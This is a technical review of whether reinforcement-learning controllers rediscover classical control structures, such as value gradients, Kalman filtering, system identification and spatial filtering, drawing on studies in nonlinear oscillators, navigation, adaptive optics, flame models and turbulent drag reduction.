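The best action depends on the state only through the co-state, λ. Along an optimal path, the rate of change of λ is a matrix times λ plus a term that does not contain λ. This also holds for nonlinear plants, although the matrix then changes along the path. Several recent recurrent networks update their memory by a rule of this form, but the older LSTM and GRU do not.

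Pontryagin's equations specify the value of λ at the end of the run, but a network has to compute forwards from the start. The network can still track λ, because on an optimal path the current state and time determine it.

The linear-Gaussian case shows how this account fits together with the Kalman filter. Take a plant in continuous time, where a prime means rate of change:

x′ = Ax + Bu + process noise, y = Cx + sensor noise

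With a running cost of ½(xᵀQx + uᵀRu), the Riccati equation gives a matrix P such that the cost still to come is ½xᵀPx when the state is known. The gradient is therefore Px. The LQG controller replaces x by the Kalman estimate x̂:

x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂), u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx̂

where L is the Kalman gain. Now let the memory be h = Px̂. Multiplying the first equation by P, and substituting the action and x̂ = P⁻¹h, gives

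h′ = P(A − LC − BR⁻¹BᵀP)P⁻¹h + PLy, u = −R⁻¹Bᵀh

The memory now holds an estimate of the value gradient, and the readout no longer needs P. But the Kalman gain still appears in the weight PL on each reading and in the rate at which old information fades, so a network of this kind has to weight readings according to the noise.

For the controlled random walk from the first section, P is 1.618, and the same change of coordinates gives

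h(t) = 0.146h(t−1) + y(t), u(t) = −0.382h(t)

The controller's actions are the same as before, and its memory is 1.618 times the Kalman estimate.

The two accounts lead to different predictions when P is not invertible. If a variable neither affects the cost nor influences anything that does, its row and column in P are zero, so its estimate does not affect Px̂. That fits the loss of irrelevant beliefs in the Q-learning agents, but so does any account in which memory keeps only useful information. Leeftink and colleagues do not see the two accounts as rivals, because the memory they describe is a function of the belief.

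### An experiment on a nonlinear oscillator

On a nonlinear plant, the value gradient is generally a nonlinear function of the state, so a linear probe can in principle tell the two apart. Leeftink and colleagues used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simple model of a nerve cell's voltage v and a slower variable w:

v′ = v − v³/3 − w + u, w′ = v

Without control, the system oscillates forever. The agent has to bring both variables to zero using actions between −1 and 1, but it observes only v/2. The researchers used PPO to train six types of recurrent network on this task, training each type ten times from different random initial weights. Separately, they computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically and recorded the state and the value gradient at every step.

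They then started the trained agents from the same initial conditions and fitted linear probes from the agents' memory to the optimal states and gradients. The score is R², the share of variance that a probe explains on trajectories left out of the fit. A linear fit from the true state to the value gradient has an R² of 0.87, and a memory that held only the state, in linear form, could not exceed this ceiling. The researchers recomputed the ceiling for the states each agent visited, so the differences in the table are not exactly the score minus 0.87.

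| Network type | State, R² | Value gradient, R² | Difference from ceiling | Value gradient after extra training signal, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.810 | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 |
| GRU | 0.929 | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 |
| minGRU | 0.960 | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 |
| minLSTM | 0.953 | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 |
| LRU | 0.947 | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 |
| S6 | 0.959 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 |

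When trained on reward alone, only S6, whose update weights depend on the current input, clearly beat the ceiling. Most other networks scored about as well as they would if they stored the state and nothing else about the gradient. So this experiment gives little support to the idea that reward alone teaches networks to store value gradients.

The agents in the last column had an additional training objective, which required a linear readout of the actor's memory to match the gradient of the critic's value estimate with respect to the observation. This raised the scores of every type except LRU clearly above the ceiling. The GRU scored highest even though it lacks the update rule that the theory requires, so the training signal seems to have mattered more than the form of the network. The extra objective also raised returns on a simulated running task without velocity readings and on two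 simulated humanoid robots, though only marginally for S6 on the humanoids. Storing a value gradient in memory therefore seems useful, even if agents rarely learn to do so without the extra objective.

The state scores look like better news for the Kalman filter, but they don't show that the agents learned one. As described, the task has no sensor noise. Rearranging the first equation of the oscillator gives

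w = v − v³/3 + u − v′

so an agent can calculate the hidden variable from the present voltage, its last action and the change since the previous reading. A network that subtracts successive readings would score well on the probe, yet it would perform badly with a noisy sensor. The agent also receives one of the two state variables directly. If the score averages both variables equally and the probe reads the voltage perfectly, the scores of 0.81 to 0.96 correspond to only 0.62 to 0.92 for w.

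The probe's targets come from optimal trajectories, so an agent that steers differently may also score lower regardless of what its memory holds. This could explain part of the LSTM's poor result. Leeftink and colleagues do not report the same probes on untrained networks, and they did not alter the memory to see whether the actions changed as either account predicts.

### Testing whether noise sets the weights

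The right weight on a new reading depends on the noise, which is what makes it a good test for a Kalman filter. In continuous time, as Lee derives by minimising the growth of the estimate's variance, the gain is

L = ΣCᵀV⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance of the estimation error and V is the covariance of the sensor noise. For a random walk with process noise W, the error variance changes at the rate W − Σ²/V. It settles at √(WV), so the gain settles at √(W/V). An agent that has learned this rule should double its gain when the process noise is four times as strong and halve it when the sensor noise is four times as strong. If both noises increase by the same factor, the gain should not change.

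*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) came closest to running such a test on agents trained by reinforcement learning. In its task, a target appears on the ground for 0.3 seconds, one to four metres away. The agent has to steer to the remembered position and stop within 65 centimetres of it. There are no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position by adding up its own movements. It can estimate its speed from its last command and a noisy speed reading.

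In the main experiment, the noise in the actual movement had a standard deviation of 0.2 times the maximum speed, and the noise in the reading 0.1 times. The command sets the speed afresh at every step, so the best weight on the reading is simply

0.2²/(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

With the two noise levels swapped, the best weight is 0.2.

The researchers tested these weights indirectly, by increasing one or both noise levels after training and recording how much accuracy the agents lost. With a fixed weight of 0.8, raising the reading noise from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the variance of the speed estimate from 0.008 to 0.52, in units of the squared maximum speed. Raising the movement noise from 0.2 to 1 increases it only to 0.046. With a weight of 0.2, raising the movement noise increases the variance more. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with a built-in extended Kalman filter, a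 version of the filter for nonlinear plants, at each pair of noise levels.

The result depended on the architecture. In one design, a recurrent network handled memory and passed its output to a memoryless network, which chose or evaluated actions. These agents lost accuracy in much the same pattern as the reference agents with the correct weight. Training them with the noise levels swapped also swapped the pattern. But agents whose critic was a single recurrent network relied more on the less reliable source. They improved only with much longer training or a larger difference between the noise levels.

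The swap is the best available evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to weight sources according to how noisy they are, because a fixed habit of averaging would not produce it. The test is still coarse, since it covers only two pairs of noise levels and shows which source got more weight, but not whether the learned weight was 0.8 or, say, 0.65. Measuring the weight directly seems feasible, because Zhang and colleagues could decode the agent's position from its memory. With their time step of 0.1 seconds, adding 10 cm/s to one speed reading should move the decoded position by 0.8 centimetres in one agent and 0.2 centimetres in the other.

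The learned weights also mattered outside the training conditions. When the researchers doubled the speed that each joystick command produced, the agents with separate memory and action networks performed best and tracked their position most accurately. Giving more weight to the speed reading may explain this, since it brings the estimate closer to the true speed. If the true speed is 2 and the command implies 1, a weight of 0.8 on the reading gives an estimate of 1.8, while a weight of 0.2 gives 1.2.

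Prediction errors are a more direct signal than reward for learning such weights. *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network that has the structure of a Kalman filter built in. Policy gradients train only the network's control weights. It adjusts its gain according to the correlation between successive prediction errors, which is zero at the optimal gain. For the random walk with an optimal gain of 0.618, a gain of 0.3 would produce a correlation of about 0.38 because the estimate lags behind, and a gain of 0.9 would produce about −0.25 because the estimate overcorrects.

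The network does not need to be given the noise levels. After the researchers cut the variance of the velocity sensor's noise from 0.25 to 0.01, prediction soon became nearly optimal again, although some of the filter's gains took much longer to settle. Correlation between prediction errors could also be used to test agents trained on reward. If a probe extracts a state estimate from an agent's memory, and the agent has learned something like a Kalman filter, the errors in predicting the next reading from that estimate should be uncorrelated over time.

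### Transformers and unknown noise levels

The navigation agents learned one weight for one pair of noise levels. A more capable estimator would work out the noise levels from its readings and adjust its weight accordingly. The evidence for this kind of estimator comes from transformers, which process a window of past inputs at every step instead of updating a memory. Their central operation, attention, computes a weighted average over the window.

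Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, show by construction that the transformer architecture can approximate a Kalman filter. Their transformer takes its own past estimates and the past readings as inputs. It applies the Kalman update to each pair and averages the results, giving more weight to those closer to the latest result. As a parameter β grows, the weights concentrate more sharply and the output approaches the ordinary Kalman update. For a given β, the error stays below a fixed bound at all times, and halving that bound requires four times the β. The transformer can also replace the filter in an LQG controller and keep the plant's state as close as desired to its state under LQG.

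Goel and Bartlett put the Kalman gain into this transformer's weights by hand rather than training it, and they leave the question of what training would find to future work. With a window of one step, the construction is exactly the Kalman filter, so most of the proof shows that the error from attending to more steps can be kept small.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained transformers on prediction rather than reward. Each training example was a new linear system with eight state variables and randomly drawn dynamics and noise levels. The transformer received the system's description and up to 40 readings, and learned to predict the next reading. As the number of readings grew, its predictions approached those of the Kalman filter for that system. They remained close when only the Kalman filter was given the noise levels, so the transformer may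 have inferred them from the readings.

However, prediction accuracy is not very sensitive to the gain. For a random walk with a sensor noise variance of 1 and a process noise variance of 0.25, the best gain is 0.39. A filter with a gain of 0.618 would have a 25% larger squared error in its state estimate, but only a 6% larger one in predicting the next reading. Akram and Vikalo compared the transformer with the full Kalman filter and with regressions that ignore the dynamics. A filter tuned to the average noise level would have been a more demanding comparison, since it would show how much adjusting to each system contributed.

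Withholding the dynamics as well made the task much harder. The transformer then behaved most like a regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent when the system had eight state variables, but with two, its predictions again approached those of a Kalman filter that had the full description. In the two-variable case, it had apparently learned to estimate the system's dynamics and state at the same time, which control engineers would do with a pair of coupled filters.

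### Identifying the plant while controlling it

The belief can cover unknown properties of the plant as well as unknown states. For example, an engineer can treat a drone's mass as an extra state variable that never changes. If the readings of such a constant are equally noisy and there is no prior information, the Kalman gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the estimate is the plain average of the readings. An agent with memory could learn to do something similar without being explicitly trained to estimate the mass. This is called implicit system identification.

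The clearest example in flight is the drone controller in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025). They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes and motors, and trained a separate policy for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained one small recurrent network, with 16 memory units and 2,084 parameters, to imitate all 1,000 policies without telling it which drone it was flying. The network can learn from the drone's response to its first commands, whereas a policy without memory would have to choose cautious actions that suit every drone. The network flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining.

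A linear probe of the network's memory predicted the ratio of maximum thrust to weight with an R² of 0.949 in new simulated flights. The prediction quickly reached the right range and then improved, as one would expect from a running estimate. The final network learned by imitation, though, so reward influenced it only through the policies it copied. Its success shows that a very small memory can hold such an estimate, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning would find the same solution directly.

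The flight tests suggest that the network uses this information. When the researchers rested a tool on a hovering drone, it adapted to the extra weight without a lasting altitude error, as it would with integral action. The network had trained on sequences of only five seconds, yet it flew for several minutes at a time. This does not require a memory that lasts for minutes, because the policy's inputs include its previous action, so the thrust it takes to hover gives fresh evidence of the weight at every step. However, in a simulator where the thrust-to-weight ratio was 12, compared with at most 5 in training, the drone remained stable but had a substantial altitude error.

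In real flights, several drones oscillated slowly up and down when their velocity readings came straight from a motion-capture system. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suspect that the policy estimates how strongly the drone responds by comparing changes in velocity with its recent commands, and a delay would spoil that comparison.

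They describe this as an over-reliance on velocity, but the policy had trained on true velocities from the simulator, and a Kalman filter designed for a perfect sensor would rely on velocity just as heavily. They suggest training with noisier velocity readings and adding an accelerometer. If the policy weights its inputs as a Kalman filter does, the added noise should make it rely less on velocity, and measuring how much less would further test whether noise sets the weights.

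## Do agents learn to filter in space as well as in time?

With a single sensor, an agent can reduce noise only by averaging over time. Many plants have a grid of sensors, so a controller can also combine readings from neighbouring sensors. Agents learn to do this, usually through a convolutional network, which computes each output from a small patch of nearby inputs and applies the same weights at every position.

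Most studies infer the filtering from better performance. *On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control* (Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated a learned controller's weights at a telescope in southern France. The controller combined neighbouring readings and favoured one direction, probably that of the wind. There seems to be no study in which an agent controlling a nonlinear plant learned feedback, a temporal filter and a spatial filter together without help from its design. The telescope experiment comes closest, but its designers built in part of the feedback.

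### What neighbouring readings add

Neighbouring readings help suppress noise when the true values are similar and the sensor errors are independent. Suppose the true values at two neighbouring points have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each sensor adds noise of variance 1. The best estimate of the first value from its own sensor is 0.5 times the reading, with a mean squared error of 0.5. With both sensors, the best weights are 0.37 on the first reading and 0.28 on its neighbour, and the error falls to 0.37. If the noise variance is only 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. The best spatial weights therefore depend on the noise variance, as the Kalman gain does.

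Neighbours also help with prediction when a pattern moves. Over a few milliseconds, wind carries turbulent air across a telescope almost unchanged, which astronomers call frozen flow. If the wind blows at 10 m/s and the controller acts with a delay of 2 ms, the pattern moves 2 cm in the meantime. With measurement points 20 cm apart, this is a tenth of the spacing, so a simple prediction for each point is

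0.9 × (its own reading) + 0.1 × (the reading one point upwind)

At 30 m/s the shift is 6 cm, and the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. In Kolmogorov's standard model of turbulence, the squared error from ignoring the shift grows as the 5/3 power of the shift, so tripling the wind speed makes the squared error about six times as large.

A controller can make a similar prediction from one sensor's past readings, because the passing pattern also changes the reading at a fixed point. With one reading y per millisecond, extending the latest trend 2 ms ahead gives y(t) + 2(y(t) − y(t−1)), or 3y(t) − 2y(t−1). This multiplies the variance of the sensor noise by 13, whereas the spatial prediction with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 multiplies it by 0.82. Using more past readings would reduce the amplification.

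Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that a controller filters in space. To test this, researchers have to examine the weights it gives to neighbouring points or remove those points from its input. The weights can also help them distinguish noise suppression from prediction, since noise suppression alone calls for equal weights on both sides of a point, while prediction calls for more weight upwind.

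### Adaptive optics and its classical controllers

Starlight arrives at a telescope distorted, because it has passed through air of varying temperature. Adaptive optics corrects the distortion in a loop that runs hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. The light reflects off a deformable mirror, whose surface many small actuators push and pull.
2. A wavefront sensor measures the distortion that remains. A pyramid sensor, for example, splits the light into four images and compares them.
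3. A computer multiplies the measurements by a reconstruction matrix, which turns them into an estimated error at each actuator. Engineers find this matrix by moving each actuator slightly, recording the sensor's response and inverting the result.
4. The controller uses these errors to compute new commands for the mirror.

The turbulence changes before the mirror moves, because exposure, readout and computation together take at least two frames, according to Nousiainen, Rajani and colleagues (2022) in *Towards on-sky adaptive optics control using reinforcement learning*.

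The usual controller is an integrator. If o(t) is the estimated error at an actuator and v(t) is its command, the law is

v(t) = v(t−1) − g·o(t)

with one gain g for all actuators. This is the integral term of a PID controller. The delay limits the gain: if a reading reflects the command from one, two or three frames earlier, the loop becomes unstable at gains of 2, 1 and 0.618 respectively. A low gain leaves a larger lag, while a high gain amplifies noise. The reconstruction matrix already combines many sensor readings, so even the integrator involves some spatial processing, but it takes no account of the wind.

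LQG control can do so because its Kalman filter predicts the distortion from a model. Landman, Haffert and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-optimizing adaptive optics control with Reinforcement Learning for high-contrast imaging* that LQG needs a linear model of the turbulence and the mirror, with carefully calibrated parameters. They report that the planet-imaging instruments SPHERE and GPI used LQG for vibrations in the largest-scale distortions and integrators with tuned gains for the finer ones.

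The reinforcement-learning studies described here used integrators, not LQG, as their classical baselines. Their results therefore show how much a learned controller improves on an integrator, but not whether it matches LQG, the classical controller it would be rediscovering.

### Better images in simulation

Landman and colleagues began with a problem that involves only time. They trained an LSTM to correct the overall tilt of the wavefront in two directions. With three vibrations in each direction, the remaining error in simulation was about six times smaller than with the best integrator. In a laboratory version, it was 2.2 times smaller. They also trained a network in the laboratory on a vibration whose frequency and amplitude changed at random. Without further training, it reduced vibrations at every frequency tested, while an integrator with a gain of 0.6 amplified those above 1.25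 Hz. The network must have inferred the relevant properties of each vibration from its recent inputs.

They then simulated an 8-metre telescope with a mirror of 41 × 41 actuators, about 20 cm apart, and a delay of 2 ms. One layer of air moved at 10 m/s and another at 30 m/s, at 45 degrees to the first. In effect, every actuator had its own copy of the same small LSTM, which received inputs and memory from a 3 × 3 patch of actuators. Close to the star, the network reduced the unwanted starlight by up to a factor of 100 compared with an integrator with an optimised gain. A network trained on random winds of 10 to 40 m/s, from any direction, still reduced it by more than a factor of ten.

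It is unclear how much of this improvement came from neighbours. Landman and colleagues point out that a 1 × 1 patch would make the network control each actuator separately, but they do not report training such a network. Comparing the two networks would have shown how much the neighbours contributed, because the 1 × 1 version would have kept the temporal memory but not the spatial filter. Their simulated sensor had no noise, so there was no reason to average neighbours to suppress it. They cite measurements from a real telescope in which spatial correlations were small over short times for winds below 10 m/s. This fits the weight of only 0.1 on the upwind reading in the example above.

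The evidence for filtering in time is more direct. Nousiainen, Rajani and colleagues developed PO4AO, an algorithm that learns a model of the loop and trains a convolutional policy on that model's predictions. In their 2022 simulations, it reduced unwanted starlight by a factor of 4 to 7 for a bright star and 3 to 9 for a faint one, compared with a well-tuned integrator. Older readings and commands were useful. For one network size, using 25 past frames instead of 10 lowered the total squared error from 4,101 to 2,934, while the integrator scored 10,085. Every network in this comparison used 3 × 3 filters, so the comparison does not show whether wider spatial filters would also help.

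They also tested whether the policy depended on the wind by training it with wind speeds halved and directions changed by 90 degrees, then running it in the original wind. It still outperformed the integrator close to the star, but it left a pronounced halo of scattered light farther out. The policy had evidently learned something specific to the training wind. However, a filter that used only each actuator's history would also perform worse after the change in speed.

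Rotating the wind without changing its speed would separate the two explanations. The readings at a single point have the same statistics whichever way the pattern crosses it, so only a spatial filter should perform worse. In *Integrating Supervised and Reinforcement Learning for Predictive Control*, Pou, Smith and colleagues (2024) rotated the wind by 90 degrees in one test, but they let the agent continue learning. They found that it adapted faster than a new agent trained from scratch, which does not show what the original policy had learned.

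In their main experiments, the agent added a small correction to the commands of an integrator on a simulated 40 × 40 mirror. This raised the Strehl ratio, which is the peak brightness of a star's image as a percentage of what perfect optics would give. For a faint star, the ratio rose by about 10 percentage points in strong turbulence and over 2 in weak turbulence. For a bright star, it rose by 4 and 1 points respectively. The integrator already had optimised gains and used the same neural network to interpret the sensor, so these improvements came from the learned correction.

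To check that the agent was predicting, Pou and colleagues compared its commands with those of an integrator without delay. Over 2,000 frames, the agent's commands were on average closer to that integrator's commands than the ordinary integrator's were. This is good evidence that the agent was predicting, but not of where it got the information to do so. The reward also penalised large differences between neighbouring commands, so a smooth mirror surface would not be evidence that the agent had discovered spatial smoothing.

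The best indirect evidence for spatial filtering comes from a simulation with a misaligned sensor. In *Adaptive Optics control using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nousiainen, Rajani and colleagues (2021) simulated a 24 × 24 mirror and shifted the sensor relative to it by up to 28% of the width of a sensor cell. They left the reconstruction matrix unchanged, so the error estimated for each actuator partly belonged to its neighbours. Their controller, which chose commands by planning with a learned convolutional model, performed almost as well as before, with a small loss in the finest details. To undo such a shift, a controller must weight neighbouring readings or commands, because a single actuator's history is not enough.

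This controller began to outperform the integrator after 1,600 frames, or 3.2 seconds of operation, not counting pauses for training. It also followed the delay-free commands closely in a sample from one actuator. But planning took 80 to 120 ms per frame, far too long for a loop with a new frame every 2 ms. PO4AO later solved this by training a policy to produce the commands directly.

### Results from a real telescope

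In 2025, Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues tested PO4AO on the 1.52-metre telescope at the Observatoire de Haute-Provence. Its mirror has 241 actuators, about 15 of which span the aperture. The loop ran at 500 frames per second, and the policy received 64 past frames. The policy first learned from data that an integrator had collected with added random disturbances. Training then continued during observation, updating the policy every two seconds.

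The table shows the Strehl ratios from the best recording of each controller. A higher magnitude means a fainter star.

| Night and star | Magnitude | PO4AO | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night, Vega, with strong vibration | 0.09 | 12.1% | 10.5% |
| Second night, Vega | 0.09 | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| Second night, HD 177809 | 5.72 | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| Second night, HR 8004 | 6.66 | 18.9% | 9.9% |
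| Third night, α Cas | 2.20 | 13.3% | 8.0% |

On the second night, the ratio between the two controllers rose from 1.5 for the brightest star to 1.9 for the faintest. Better noise filtering could explain this, but so could the integrator's fixed gain of 0.4. The best gain is lower for faint stars, and the researchers acknowledge that 0.4 was probably not optimal.

On the third night, the researchers used a faster version of the integrator and tuned its gain by hand. PO4AO still produced sharper images, even though its software added delay and skipped about 5% of frames. However, the sensor data showed no significant improvement, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy. They think more nights are needed to confirm the advantage over a well-tuned integrator.

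### The weights behind the commands

The third night also provided data good enough for a look at the controller itself. Nousiainen and colleagues approximated its commands by

a(t) = C₀·o(t) + C₁·o(t−1)

where a(t) lists the changes in command for 124 actuators, and o(t) and o(t−1) list the latest and previous estimated errors. They found the matrices C₀ and C₁ by regression on 15,000 frames. The diagonal entries link each actuator to its own reading, and the others link it to readings elsewhere.

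The same method was then applied to the integrator, whose law was already known, and the regression recovered it well. Each command was −0.7 times the actuator's own latest reading, with almost no weight on other places or on the previous frame. This check is useful because regression on data from a working loop can easily go wrong, as earlier sections showed.

In PO4AO's matrices, by contrast, each command also depended on neighbouring actuators, and the weights extended in a preferred direction. The researchers think this was probably the wind direction, but they report no independent wind measurement to compare it with. The preferred direction matters more than the dependence on neighbours, because any convolutional network with patches larger than one actuator puts some weight on neighbours even before training.

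The effect should also be larger here than in Landman and colleagues' simulation. The actuators are about 10 cm apart on the telescope's aperture, and the delay is three frames, or 6 ms. In that time, a 10 m/s wind would carry the pattern 6 cm, more than half the spacing, so a good predictor would give substantial weight to the upwind reading.

In time, each actuator had a negative weight on its own latest reading and a positive one on the previous reading. Derivative action produces these signs. For example, a gain of 0.7 applied to the latest error plus half its recent change gives

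−0.7 × [o(t) + 0.5(o(t) − o(t−1))] = −1.05o(t) + 0.35o(t−1)

Compensating for delay produces the same signs. If the last command has not yet affected the reading, a good controller adds the command's expected effect to the reading, so that a(t) = −0.7(o(t) + a(t−1)). Substituting the same law for a(t−1) gives −0.7o(t) + 0.49o(t−1), plus terms for older readings and commands. Nousiainen and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to the lag in the loop. PO4AO receives past commands as inputs, but the regression omits them and so cannot separate the two mechanisms. Including past commands in the regression would be a simple improvement.

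A second regression covered 18 frames. The weights were largest for the most recent eight or so, which span 16 ms, and then levelled off at a value that the researchers attribute to noise in the estimate. They had chosen the 64-frame history on the first night, when a faulty tracking motor was shaking the telescope. That night PO4AO reduced an 80 Hz vibration by a factor of 4.5 relative to the integrator, and doing so may have required a longer memory than correcting turbulence does.

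The researchers also calculated the gain that C₀ applies to different patterns across the mirror. A spatial filter applies different gains to different patterns. The smoothing weights from the first section, for instance, leave a flat pattern unchanged and remove one that alternates from point to point. The integrator applied nearly the same gain to most patterns, while PO4AO applied a range of gains. PO4AO's behavior resembles a classical design, because engineers have long tuned separate gains for different patterns according to the turbulence and noise in each. But the researchers left the weights on the previous frame out of the calculation and did not compare the gains with the best values for that night.

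The designers contributed more to feedback than to the other two components. The mirror's command is the previous command, slightly reduced, plus the policy's output, so the policy started with a leaky integrator. It had to learn how strongly to respond, how to combine past frames and how to weight neighbours. The convolutional architecture limited which spatial filters it could learn easily, but the preferred direction must have come from training if it does follow the wind. The plant is also nonlinear, because a pyramid sensor becomes less sensitive as the remaining distortion grows.

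All the regressions use data from one star on one night. Repeating them in different winds would show whether the preferred direction turns with the wind. Repeating them on stars of different brightness would show whether the weights on neighbours change with the noise, as the two-sensor example predicts. Running the same regression on an LQG controller in the same wind would allow a direct comparison between its weights and the agent's.

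### Flames and convection

In telescope optics, the controller cannot influence the turbulence, only compensate for it. In many other spatially extended systems, the controller's actions change the pattern itself. A common test case is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simplified model of unstable flame fronts and thin liquid films. For a quantity u on a ring of length L, it reads

rate of change of u = −u·u′ − u″ − u⁗

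where each prime is a derivative along the ring. Near the flat state, where u is zero, the first term is negligible. A wave with n crests then grows at the rate σ = q² − q⁴, where q = 2πn/L. If L is 22, waves with one, two or three crests grow and shorter ones die out.

LQR for this linearised system is a spatial filter. If the controller can act at every point and the cost function weights deviation and effort equally, the controller multiplies a wave with growth rate σ by σ + √(σ² + 1). The gain is 1.24 for two crests and 1.21 for three, but only 0.68 for four and 0.09 for six. The controller acts most strongly on the waves that would grow and only weakly on fine ripples that disappear by themselves.

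The ring also looks the same from every point, so the best weight between a sensor and an actuator depends only on their relative position. This makes the optimal linear controller a convolution. Designers who place identical agents along such a system and give them one shared policy impose this form from the start. That is a sensible choice, but then only the values of the trained controller's weights can count as a discovery, not its convolutional form.

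*Symmetry reduction for deep reinforcement learning active control of chaotic spatiotemporal dynamics* (2021) builds in symmetry another way, by having the agent treat shifted and mirrored copies of a pattern as the same case. The agent learned to hold the system in a steady pattern that is unstable without control. When the researchers switched the controller off, the system returned to its usual behaviour, so the agent was holding the pattern in place with feedback rather than steering the system to a stable state.

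The agent trained at a length of 22 but also stabilised rings of length 21 and 23 without retraining. The patterns it found at those lengths were not simply stretched or compressed copies of the original. When the researchers added noise to both measurements and actions, the agent maintained its performance better than agents without the symmetry reduction. This robustness could come from a spatial filter, strong feedback or the built-in symmetry, and the experiments do not separate these causes.

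Thermal convection is a harder test. In a fluid layer heated from below, warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, and a controller can influence this motion by varying the temperature along a boundary. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) argues that earlier agents were limited because they had no memory and because their networks received the flow as one long list of numbers, which discarded information about which readings were neighbours.

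A network without this spatial information can still learn a spatial filter, but it has to learn the weights separately at every position. A linear map from 100 sensors to 100 actuators has 10,000 weights, while a convolution over three neighbouring readings has three. The convection study therefore uses convolutional policies on local patches. It compares single-agent and multi-agent versions, each with and without a GRU for memory, so the effect of memory can be measured separately.

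The study also constrains the actions, because poorly trained policies tend to push the actuators to their limits in patterns with no spatial order. One constraint subtracts the average action from each one, so settings of 3, 1, 1 and 3 become 1, −1, −1 and 1, and uniform heating becomes no action. Others cap the size of the actions and penalise abrupt changes in space and time. A smooth heating pattern may therefore come more from the penalties than from a learned filter. One could measure the learned weights more directly by shifting a warm plume slightly in the policy's inputs and recording how each heater responds.

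## When a learned controller beats an engineered one, what does it do differently?

Learned controllers have beaten engineered ones on several systems that are hard to control. Where researchers have looked for the cause, the learned controller usually either used a measurement that the engineered one ignored or pursued a different objective. It seldom won by solving the same problem better. On standard control tasks, learned controllers win less consistently, and when they do win, it is often because the classical baseline received little tuning.

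### Opposition control in turbulent flow

Turbulence raises the drag on a wall because fast fluid sweeps down towards the surface while slow fluid rises away from it. Choi, Moin and Kim proposed a way to counter this motion in 1994, known as opposition control. Sensors slightly above the wall measure v, the velocity away from the wall. The controller then blows or sucks fluid through the wall directly below, with

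(velocity at the wall) = −α·v

where the best gain α is about 1. Where fluid sinks at a speed of 0.2, for example, the wall blows upwards at 0.2. This is proportional control, and researchers found its gain and sensor height by trial and error. The best height is about 15 wall units, which in the simulations below is roughly a tenth of the distance to the middle of the channel.

In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022) first gave an agent only the wall-normal velocity v and a linear policy. Within about ten training episodes, the drag fell to the level that opposition control achieves, and the gain ended close to 1. The agent had rediscovered the classical law, but it only had to learn the gain because the researchers had already fixed the sensor height and the linear form.

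They then replaced the linear policy with a small neural network and added a second input, u, which is how much faster or slower than average the fluid moves along the channel. They trained four versions in a simulated channel barely large enough to sustain turbulence and tested them in a larger one. The learned policies reduced drag by 27%, 31%, 35% and 35%, compared with 23% for opposition control. The paper's headline figure of 37% comes from a simplified law they wrote by hand after studying these policies.

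A second group obtained similar results with a different flow solver. In *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows*, Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023) report that the agent reduced drag by 43% in a small channel, compared with 26% for opposition control. In a larger channel, the reductions were 30% and 20%. The second comparison may overstate the agent's advantage, because the paper cites an earlier simulation in a channel of the larger size in which opposition control reduced drag by about 24%. Using that figure, the advantage would be 6 percentage points rather than 10.

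### What the maps of the learned policies show

Each of these policies depends on only two velocities, u and v, so the researchers could plot its action for every combination of them. The map of opposition control consists of horizontal bands, because the action changes gradually with v and ignores u. The learned maps in Sonoda and colleagues' study instead have one region of strong blowing and one of strong suction, with an abrupt boundary between them. In two of the four policies the boundary is tilted, so the action depends on both velocities. In the other two it is almost vertical, so the action depends almost entirely on u.

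Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues (2023) mapped their own policies in *Drag-reduction strategies in wall-bounded turbulent flows using deep reinforcement learning* and found much the same dependence. The wall blows where the fluid above it is faster than average and sucks where the fluid is slower, while the wall-normal velocity v has little effect.

Suppose a fast patch of fluid, with u = 3, sinks at a speed of 0.2. Opposition control blows at 0.2, while a policy that switches between blowing and sucking based on u blows at its limit of 1. If the same patch rises at 0.2, opposition control sucks at 0.2 and the switching policy still blows at 1. The two laws differ in strength almost everywhere, but they agree on direction when fast fluid sinks or slow fluid rises, the motions that cause most of the drag.

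To find out which feature mattered, Sonoda and colleagues tested a series of simplified laws in the larger channel. A proportional law on u with a slope of 0.1 reduced drag by 20%, slightly less than opposition control. Slopes of 0.5 and 1 gave 30% and 32%, and a pure switch gave the 37%. Making the law on v steeper reduced its effect, and a pure switch on v reduced drag by only 9%. So neither the extra measurement nor the nonlinearity was enough by itself.

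One of the learned policies produced a wave of blowing and suction that reversed direction at every control update, which raises the suspicion that the agent exploited the simulator. Sonoda and colleagues tested the policy in a second solver with a different numerical method. It reduced drag by 35%, compared with 31% in the original solver, while opposition control reduced drag by 25%, compared with 23%, so the policy's advantage did not depend on the solver. They also replayed the wave without feedback from the flow, and it hardly reduced drag, so the policy's success depends on reacting to the flow. But the interval between control updates sets the wave's timing, so the result might change with a different interval. It would also be very difficult to build a wall that can switch this fast at thousands of points.

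Some of the advantage is specific to the small training channel. When Guastoni and colleagues moved to the larger channel, drag reduction fell by 6 percentage points under opposition control and by 13 under the learned policy. They suggest that the small channel has room for only one slow streak of fluid, so the agent never learned how several streaks interact.

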